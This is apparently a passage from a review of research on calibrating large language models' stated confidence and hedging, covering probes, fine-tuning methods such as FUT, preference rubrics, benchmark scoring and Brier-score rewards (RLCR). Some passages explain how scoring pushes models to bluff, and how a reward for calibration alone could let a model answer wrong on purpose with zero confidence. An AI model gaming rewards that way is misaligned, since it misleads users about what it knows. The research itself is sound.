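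*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* gives less reason to trust stated confidence. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one direction in the activations tracked how often the model answered a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. A second direction, which predicted the model's stated confidence, was almost perpendicular to the first, with a cosine below 0.04. When the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the directions for high accuracy and high confidence were partly opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63.

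The two signals could be related even though their directions are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are almost perpendicular, and measurements along both can still rise and fall together. The studies also used different models and prompts, so both could be right. Gemma's stated confidence was moderately informative, but small models often do much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on their hidden states can still separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

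*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in a model that predicts future events. Classifiers trained on the model's activations recovered a well-calibrated confidence, which the model distorted when it stated a probability. But a classifier trained on correct answers can find information that the model never uses, so these results show only that the activations contain the information.

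Simple instructions provide evidence that models can use their knowledge when expressing confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked models short factual questions and converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score. They compared ordinary answers, answers from models told to hedge when uncertain, and confidence stated as a number. The table gives the AUROC for each, with refusals counted as zero confidence.

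| Model | Ordinary wording | Told to hedge when uncertain | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

An instruction to hedge contains no facts about the questions, so Claude's improvement must come from information it already had. GPT-5 also had useful information, but it showed up in its numerical confidence and hardly at all in its hedges, the reverse of Claude's pattern. A model's stated confidence can therefore track its reliability well in one form of expression and be close to chance in another.

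This information has limits however well a model expresses it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found in a review of published results that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would also withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%. They argue that models should hedge such answers instead, so that readers still get the correct ones and are warned about the rest.

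### How knowledge and imitation could combine

Pure imitation can't explain why Gemma's rating changed with the swapped activations, or why Claude's hedges became so much more informative after one instruction. Accurate reporting of internal confidence can't explain why a marker's meaning changes between tasks. A mixture fits better. As a rough sketch, let k be the model's internal confidence in an answer and h the level of certainty that is customary in the setting. The certainty of the wording is then

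$$t=(1-w)\,h+w\,k$$

where w is the weight on internal confidence. Pure imitation would mean that w is 0, and accurate reporting that it is 1.

Suppose that w is 0.3. In a quiz where people usually sound sure, h might be 0.9, and in a cautious setting it might be 0.5:

| Internal confidence | Certainty of wording, h = 0.9 | Certainty of wording, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

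Within each setting, the model sounds surer of the answers it is more confident in, but a confidence gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.15 in the wording. Across settings, the order can reverse, so that an answer with 0.4 confidence in the quiz sounds surer than one with 0.9 confidence in the cautious setting. This is consistent with markers that are steady within a task, close together in meaning and unreliable across tasks.

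The sketch leaves out that the weight must differ between words and numbers, since GPT-5 and Claude each did much better with one than the other. If w is positive, markers should never move in the opposite direction from internal confidence within one setting. The negative values of Y could still occur if the internal confidence was wrong, as it often is in tuned models that give the same false answer every time, or if the counts were too small.

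Experiments could estimate how much a model's stated confidence depends on its knowledge by changing what the model knows without changing how it phrases answers. Researchers could teach a model the founding dates of some villages but not others, using text with the same wording throughout, and then ask about all of the villages in the same setting. If the model hedged less on the dates it had learned, its wording would depend on its knowledge. If it hedged equally on all the dates, it would be following the usual phrasing for that kind of question.

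Lowering h to fix overconfident wording makes a model sound less certain about everything, including what it knows well. Raising w instead makes its hedges more informative, provided that its internal confidence is reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* describes one attempt to raise w through training.

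## Changing hedging through the training data

Developers can also try to match a model's hedging to its confidence by changing its training examples. These experiments test whether the wording of training data causes models to sound certain. If it does, a model trained on hedged answers should hedge more while giving much the same answers as before.

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that weren't asked to express doubt hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Adding more hedges won't make them a better predictor unless they go on the answers most likely to be wrong.

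### Random and matched hedges

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with plain statements and gets 60 right. A developer then adds "I think" to 50 of the answers. Readers take a plain statement as certain and one with "I think" as 40% likely to be right. The developer could choose the 50 answers at random or pick the 50 the model is least sure of, which might include 35 of the 40 wrong answers.

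| | Hedged answers that are right | Plain answers that are right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | – | 60% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50 random hedges | 60% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 50 matched hedges | 30% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.81 |

The two sets of hedges make the answers sound equally uncertain on average. With random hedges, though, the unhedged answers are as overconfident as before, and a reader who sees "I think" learns nothing about whether the answer is right. Random hedges lower the calibration error only because the model was overconfident overall. If it had been right 90% of the time, the same hedges would have raised the error from 0.10 to 0.30.

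*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) shows that adding "possibly" to every statement improved the average calibration of two Gemma 3 models, bringing their confidence, calculated from their output probabilities, closer to their accuracy. Yona and colleagues found that asking models to express uncertainty made them sound slightly less decisive, but the models hedged some answers they were confident in and stated uncertain ones plainly.

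### Early experiments

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues worked with BlenderBot, a chatbot that answered 4.8% of trivia questions correctly. They used 50,000 questions with automatically checked answers to train a small network to predict from the chatbot's internal activations whether an answer was right.

The researchers then fine-tuned the chatbot on 25,000 questions, each with a control token, a marker in the input that showed how confident the answer should sound. A second round of training taught it to change the tone without changing the answer. Human raters judged 96% of the answers written with the "confident" token to be confident, and about 1% of those written with the other two tokens. Training data can therefore give developers close control over how certain a model sounds.

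In the final system, the chatbot used the confident token only if the network gave the answer more than a 37.5% chance of being right.

| How the chatbot chose its tone | Answers that sounded confident | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 28% | 13.7% |
| "Uncertain" token on every answer | 0.7% | 22.2% |
| Token chosen by the network | 1.9% | 38.9% |

The second row is close to a test of unmatched hedging. Every answer had the same token, and the few that still sounded confident were right more often than the original chatbot's confident answers. That figure comes from only about 27 answers, but it suggests that some of the improvement in the third row would have happened without matching.

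Overall accuracy barely changed, at 5.1%, but the final system hedged most of its right answers. On the 3,793 test questions, the original chatbot gave about 145 confident, correct answers, and the final system gave about 28. The network predicted correctness almost as well from the question alone, so it may have learned mainly which kinds of question BlenderBot tended to get wrong.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its own confidence, without a separate network. They gave it about 10,000 arithmetic questions with its own answers, and labelled each answer with its accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 20% of two-digit multiplications right, they labelled all its answers to them with 20% confidence, including easy ones like 10 × 10 = 100. The answers stayed fixed, so accuracy did not fall.

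GPT-3 was trained on addition and subtraction and tested on other problems. The table shows the mean squared error multiplied by 100. This error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline always states the single probability that worked best on the training questions.

| Test questions | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Constant baseline |
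|---|---|---|
| Several possible answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208" | 22.0 | 34.1 |
| Multiplication and division | 15.5 | 15.3 |

The training carried over well to questions with several possible answers, but on multiplication and division the trained model did no better than stating the same confidence number every time. Lin and colleagues also tried five confidence words in place of numbers. Meaningful words such as "lowest" worked slightly less well than meaningless names, perhaps because GPT-3 had already learned to use those words in particular ways.

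### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), a training method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues started with 5,654 trivia questions from PopQA and sampled ten answers to each from the model they wanted to train.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Mauritania ten times, saying Nouakchott six times and Nouadhibou four times. The researchers compare each answer with the other nine. Each Nouakchott answer matches five of the others, so its confidence is 5/9, or 0.56. Each Nouadhibou answer matches three, so its confidence is 3/9, or 0.33.

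Next, they look up a hedge for each confidence level in a table of how people interpret such phrases. The table gives "likely" for 0.56 and "somewhat doubtful" for 0.33. Another model rewrites each answer to include its hedge, which produces six examples of "It is likely that the capital is Nouakchott" and four of "It is somewhat doubtful that the capital is Nouadhibou."

Finally, they fine-tune the original model on all ten answers. This uses the same loss as pretraining, so the model should still answer Nouakchott about 60% of the time, but with a hedge that reflects its confidence. After training, the slow step of sampling and comparing ten answers is no longer necessary.

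The table shows cMFG, the usual faithfulness score, on other PopQA questions.

| Model | Before training | Before training, asked to express uncertainty | After FUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

A model that always sounded half certain would score about 0.75, so the mix of hedges is better evidence than the scores alone. After training, OLMo 2 13B called 34% of its answers "impossible", 20% "almost impossible" and 2% "certain", with the rest in between. If it had assigned those same hedges to its answers at random, it would have scored about 0.63, assuming its confidence was spread evenly across the whole range. It scored 0.78, so much of the gain comes from matching its hedges to its confidence.

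FUT slightly lowered accuracy. OLMo 2 13B's score fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The model without FUT scored higher on Natural Questions, at 48.0%, when asked to express uncertainty. But the scoring accepted any response that contained the right answer, which may favour longer responses.

This is the clearest evidence so far that the wording of fine-tuning data can determine how certain a model sounds. The model went from almost always sounding certain to almost never doing so, while the mix of answers it gave hardly changed. The result doesn't show that instruction data made the model sound certain in the first place. Shuffling the hedges among the training answers before fine-tuning would be a useful control, because it would directly measure the value of matching each hedge to its answer.

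Some of the hedges are strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." That may accurately report its confidence, but it only names someone who probably didn't direct the film. "It is impossible that..." is worse because it denies the model's own answer, when there was good reason to doubt such answers but not to rule them out. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would express similar doubt and still answer the question. The researchers also tried a different set of hedges, from "highly improbable" to "definite", and got a slightly higher score of 0.80, so the method doesn't depend on the exact phrases.

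### Where the target confidence comes from

FUT makes a model report its confidence, even if that confidence is misplaced, so FUT can't make the model hedge the confident errors that preference training seems to make more common.

In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) aimed for linguistic calibration instead. They asked Gemini 1.0 models whether each of their own answers was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as the confidence. They then adjusted these probabilities to match the models' accuracy on one or two thousand questions with known answers. After the models were fine-tuned on answers with hedges that matched the adjusted probabilities, their hedges were well calibrated on new questions from the same datasets.

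The correction didn't work on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The models were too bad at judging their own answers for the correction to fix, and the researchers left the benchmark out of the training. Readers could particularly use a warning on these questions.

The two studies differ on where the hedge should go. Chaudhry and colleagues got the best calibration by putting it after the answer, and suggest that an earlier hedge can change which answer the model gives. Zhou and colleagues had found that markers in a prompt can do this. In the FUT experiments, hedges within the sentence worked better than a separate phrase at the end, such as "It is possible." The studies used different models and measures, so either position could be better in a given case.

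Tao and colleagues used much less data. They measured how much Qwen3 8B's answers varied on 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and assigned each question one of five confidence levels. Larger models, including GPT-5, had written sentences that gave the correct answer at each level of confidence. The researchers then trained Qwen3 on 8,000 of these sentences. The table shows its results on new questions.

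| | SimpleQA error | SimpleQA AUROC | Natural Questions error | Natural Questions AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Before training, told to hedge when uncertain | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| After training | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Training helped much more on Natural Questions than on SimpleQA, even though the training questions came from SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, an instruction to hedge worked better than training, and the answers still sounded far too certain. The training sentences also paired Qwen3's uncertainty with correct answers that it may never have given. The model may therefore have learned to hedge on particular kinds of question rather than to assess its own answers.

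### Hedges in preference data

Developers can use preference data to show a model both where to hedge and where not to. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *LoGU* (2024) for long answers, such as biographies, in which some claims are right and others wrong. GPT-4o split each answer into single claims and checked them against sources such as Wikipedia. It then replaced some of the wrong claims with statements of uncertainty, so "She was born on August 15, 1974" might become "I am not sure when she was born." Finally, it joined the claims back together.

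The researchers first fine-tuned models on these revised answers. For preference training, they made a bad version of each answer that hedged the correct claims and stated the wrong ones plainly. In the training pairs, they ranked the revised answer above the original and the original above the bad version. This penalises misplaced hedges, which fine-tuning on the revised answers alone doesn't do.

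The table shows the average for each biography by Mistral 7B.

| | Original | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims | 17.7 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Wrong claims | 27.9 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Statements of uncertainty | – | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Share of definite claims that were right | 38.8% | 54.5% | 65.4% |

The experiment mainly taught the model to leave things out. Wrong claims fell by 21, but the model added only about six statements of uncertainty, so it must have dropped most of the wrong claims without mentioning any doubt. It also lost nearly a third of the right ones, and the biographies shrank from 401 to 256 tokens. A statement of uncertainty can also leave out the fact in question, as "I am not sure when she was born" does, whereas "I think she was born in 1974" gives the reader a date to check.

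Preference training alone did not teach the models to express uncertainty effectively, as the theory predicts for models that rarely hedge. Fine-tuning has to teach them to hedge before preference training can improve where they do it.

Yang and colleagues ran one of the few tests of mismatched hedges. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on answers hedged to match Mistral's errors instead of Llama's own. In biographies, the share of Llama's definite claims that were right fell from 51.9% to 46.8%, whereas training on answers hedged to match its own errors raised it to 58.5%. Mistral's data still helped slightly on two other sets of questions, and after preference training the mismatch lowered the share by only two or three points. The two models probably find many of the same facts hard, so hedges that suit one will partly suit the other and should work better than random ones.

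The right amount of hedging also depends on the reader. Human raters found the answers most helpful when the researchers aimed for uncertainty in 20% of claims. At 60%, helpfulness and fluency clearly declined.

### Rubrics that score honesty

A cheaper way to change preference data is to tell an LLM judge to reward honest doubt. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a widely used collection of answers from many models, with scores from an LLM judge. Some of the instructions for writing the answers told models to use "weakeners such as 'I guess', 'I suppose', 'probably', and 'perhaps'" when unsure. *Tulu 3* (2024) includes an adapted version of the scoring rubric for honesty, which treats an answer with no expression of uncertainty as confident. For an answer that makes a single claim, the scores are:

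| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 1 |
| Hedged | 4 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 3 |

A hedged answer is never the single best choice under this rubric, although the rubric seems to reward hedging when it is appropriate. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected scores are 1 + 4p for a plain answer, 2 + 2p for a hedged one and 3 for "I don't know". All three equal 3 when p is 0.5. Above that, the plain answer scores best, and below it "I don't know" does. A model that learned this rubric perfectly would therefore either sound certain or decline to answer.

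Scoring a hedged wrong answer 2.5 instead of 2 would fix this by making hedging the best choice whenever p was between 0.33 and 0.6. The rubric already leaves more room for hedges in longer answers, because it gives full marks to an answer with minor errors if the answer says precisely where it might be wrong.

The rubric also depends on a judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones and doesn't mark hedges down for other reasons. Developers ask judges to score other qualities besides honesty, and if a judge gives hedged answers low marks for helpfulness, those answers may become the rejected halves of preference pairs. Answers that follow the instruction to use "I guess" would then be training examples of what not to write.

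Developers still use these templates. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reprints the same rubric. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gave each of 30 models a principle for every prompt, chosen at random from helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. They tested the resulting data on skills such as mathematics and following instructions, but not on hedging.

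There is little evidence that the rubric makes models hedge better. Huang and colleagues found that Tülu 3's confident errors more than doubled during preference training, although they measured token probabilities rather than wording. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same answers, one with the honesty scores and one without, and count how often each hedges. The result might not apply to other data, since Movva and colleagues found that raters' attitudes to uncertainty differ between datasets.

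### Rewriting answers afterwards

Another option is to leave the model alone and edit what it writes. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a system that estimates how certain an answer sounds to readers, as a spread of probabilities with mean μ. It then corrects the mean using questions with known answers:

$$\mu'=\sigma\bigl(w\cdot\text{logit}(\mu)+b\bigr)$$

where logit(μ) is log(μ/(1 − μ)), σ converts the result back into a probability, and w and b are constants fitted to the data. The system looks up hedges that convey the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them.

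With the lookup, a language model doesn't have to choose words for a probability, which Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found models do badly. But other language models estimated how certain each hedge sounds, so the system may inherit any bias they share.

Across five models and three sets of questions, the system reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of question it was fitted to. It also improved what the paper calls faithfulness by up to 66%. That metric measures how surprised a reader would be to learn the truth, not whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence.

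The formula can't distinguish between answers that sound equally certain. If a model never hedges, μ is the same for every answer, and so is μ′. Every answer then gets an equally strong hedge, which improves average calibration but doesn't help readers find the errors. The system can avoid this by starting from token probabilities or agreement between samples, which differ even between such answers.

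Rewriting works on models whose weights a developer can't change, and it is easy to switch off. But every answer needs extra processing, and the editing model might change the facts along with the tone. Fine-tuning needs more processing at the start and less for each answer. FUT raised the faithfulness score of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 0.26. In MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues raised faithfulness scores by up to 0.2 just by prompting models to express uncertainty. The models and questions differed, but prompting works well enough that any training method should have to beat it.

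### New subjects, longer answers and other languages

Learned hedging carries over to similar questions. After FUT on PopQA, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, almost the same as on PopQA. But all three datasets consist of short factual questions, and the researchers don't regard this as a strict test of transfer. GPT-3's mixed results in arithmetic suggest that calibration can fail to transfer even between related skills.

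Liu and colleagues found that, in models without FUT, the accuracy of answers with a given marker varied a lot between datasets. It would help to repeat their test on a model trained with FUT, to see whether a hedge like "likely" then means the same thing in history as in medicine.

Yang and colleagues trained their models on long answers, and the models' long answers also improved on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions not used in the training. The share of Llama 3's definite claims that were right rose from 77.9% to 87.3%. The FUT experiments used only short answers, and a model that has learned to hedge one fact at a time may not hedge well in a paragraph that contains ten.

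It is unknown whether hedging learned in English carries over to other languages, and Ulmer and colleagues list more languages as a direction for future research. Even if hedging does carry over, developers who use FUT would probably need a new table of hedges for each language, based on how its speakers interpret them.

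## Changing hedging through the reward

A model can learn to guess even if nobody prefers a confident tone. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than saying "I don't know", however small p is.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models still bluff after later training because most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked, including Humanity's Last Exam, nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training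 methods. Reinforcement learning with a checker usually scores attempts the same way, so training also rewards guessing.

Cleaner training text would not remove the problem, because many facts appear too rarely for a model to learn them. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

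*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The last row shows GPT-5-mini after it was told that only right answers count and that it should therefore guess if unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
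| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The instruction to guess raised the share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 55.9, so about 9% of the extra guesses were right. GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining to answer questions it would have got wrong, and the usual score penalised it for that.

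This argument explains why models guess, but not why the guesses sound certain. A grader that checks only the city gives "I think it's Nouakchott" the same point as "It's Nouakchott", so a model loses nothing by keeping the hedge. Scoring discourages hedging only if the grader marks it down. LLM judges sometimes do, and a program that requires an exact match with the reference answer always does.

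### Penalties for wrong answers

Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives the second penalty as 2, which is a slip.)

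Earlier tests also penalised errors, but most did not tell the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in every question, beginning "Answer only if you are > t confident". A wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong film director, and without a stated threshold the model has to guess how cautious to be. They also propose adding this instruction to the main benchmarks rather than creating another specialised test, because developers focus most on the main ones.

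In 2026 the team tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, with no retraining. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question if the instructions didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 if they did. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models averaged less than zero. They would have scored better by never answering, so they were still too confident.

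A threshold also doesn't reward hedging. "I think it's Nouakchott" counts as an answer and gains or loses as much as a plain statement. The best response is therefore either a plain answer or "I don't know", as with the honesty rubric for preference data. To reward degrees of confidence, the score has to depend on the confidence stated in the response.

### Why squared error rewards honest confidence

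Suppose that a model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The first term in the reward is for correct answers. The second subtracts the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome.

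If the answer has a probability p of being right, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p. The average is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)\,q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

In the last form, the model loses the square of the gap between its stated confidence, q, and its true chance of being right, p. Stating its confidence honestly, with q = p, therefore gives the highest expected reward, p². Since p² grows with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

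Suppose that, given what the model has learned, Nouakchott has a 60% chance of being right and Nouadhibou a 40% chance.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouakchott | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Nouakchott | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Nouakchott | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Nouadhibou | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| A city that is certainly wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer with a stated confidence of 1 earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 point if it is wrong, which is threshold scoring with t = 0.5. An answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores zero whether it is right or wrong, the same as "I don't know". The Brier term extends the scoring to all the confidence levels in between.

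Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model that accurately reports 60% confidence in its answer earns −0.24 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrong and reports zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could teach models to do this.

The penalty also has to be bounded. The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, rewards honest confidence too, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, the honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would again earn more.

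### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B to maximise correctness alone and another to maximise the combined reward. The second copy had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

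The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on six other collections covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The error in the table is the expected calibration error.

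| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA error | Others, accuracy | Others, AUROC | Others, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

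The model with the correctness reward got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. On the other collections, it got 46% wrong and had a calibration error of 0.46. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer would have the same calibration errors at those accuracies. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

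The base model was already overconfident before it was trained with the correctness reward. Its figures imply that it was about 93% confident on average while getting 40% of the questions right. Training on correctness made the model more accurate but did not reward it for lowering its stated confidence.

Much of RLCR's gain on HotpotQA comes from lowering confidence overall. Its average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would score 0.235, so it would get most of the improvement without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence did distinguish them to some extent, while the confidence of the model trained on correctness did not at all.

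The researchers varied the reward and the written analysis separately and found that the reward mattered far more. Asking the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, but cut its output by more than half.

RLCR transferred to new subjects better than the alternatives, but its error of 0.21 is still large. The researchers also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA and above 1 on the other datasets.

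Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. RLCR reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost the same accuracy as the correctness reward. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 improved calibration further, including on other subjects. But it lowered accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% with RLCR alone to 43.8%, so the fine-tuning may have weakened other abilities.

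### Correcting the reward in preference training

RLCR needs questions with known answers. Leng and colleagues developed two methods for ordinary preference training, where a reward model supplies the score. Both modify proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm, and use confidence stated as a number from 0 to 10.

PPO-M changes the reward model. The researchers attached a high or a low confidence score to the chosen and rejected answers in preference data, then fine-tuned an existing reward model on the loss

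$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r_{\text{chosen, high}}-r_{\text{chosen, low}}\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(r_{\text{rejected, low}}-r_{\text{rejected, high}}\bigr)$$

This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, instead of high confidence on both.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. The system removes the stated confidence from an answer, gets the reward r̂ for what remains, and compares it with a running average of recent rewards, Δ. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

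$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer with a reward of 3 ends up with 4.6 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and 1.8 if it is 0.2. An answer with a reward of −1 ends up with −2.6 at the higher confidence and 0.2 at the lower, so a poor answer does better with low confidence.

Unlike the Brier reward, this formula doesn't favour honest intermediate values. For any given answer the reward is linear in s, so the model earns the most by stating complete confidence if the answer is better than average and none if it is worse. PPO-M has a similar limitation. It compares only high scores with low ones, so the reward model never learns what 6 out of 10 should mean. Both methods also treat a preferred answer as correct.

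The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly, without reasoning first.

| Questions | Method | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | PPO | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| | PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| | PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77.0% |
| SciQ (science) | PPO | 0.07 | 0.65 | 91.1% |
| | PPO-M | 0.03 | 0.61 | 89.8% |
| | PPO-C | 0.03 | 0.59 | 90.6% |
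| TruthfulQA | PPO | 0.43 | 0.54 | 46.5% |
| | PPO-M | 0.40 | 0.58 | 47.0% |
| | PPO-C | 0.35 | 0.49 | 44.6% |

Calibration error fell in all six comparisons with ordinary PPO, but AUROC also fell in four of them. In these tests the methods mainly brought overall confidence closer to overall accuracy, as random hedges can do for an overconfident model. A user would still learn little about which answers to check. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, PPO-M scored 8.05 and PPO-C scored 7.87, both close to ordinary PPO's 8.00.

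### From calibrated numbers to calibrated wording

A model can learn to report accurate confidence scores and still write its answers without hedges. In RLCR, the model states its confidence in a separate field, and the reward gives no credit for hedging in the answer itself. On HotpotQA, the answer has to match the reference text exactly, so "I think it's Nouakchott" would count as wrong. The model can express doubt in its analysis, but a chatbot might not show that analysis to the user.

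Damani and colleagues measured only the confidence scores, so their results don't show whether the wording also changes. One can change without the other, since GPT-5's stated scores were much more informative than its hedges. A useful test would be to ask a model trained with RLCR ordinary questions, without requesting a confidence score, and see whether it hedges the answers it would have given a low score.

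Developers could convert the numbers into hedges using a table of how readers interpret each hedge, as some supervised methods do. Printing the number itself works for some purposes but can sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

Another approach is to reward wording for its effect on a listener. Let d be the answer's decisiveness, the probability a listener assigns to the answer being true. Replacing q with d in the Brier reward gives an average of p² − (d − p)², which is highest when the wording makes the listener's confidence match the answer's probability of being correct. This reward would train linguistic calibration directly, whatever phrasing the model used.

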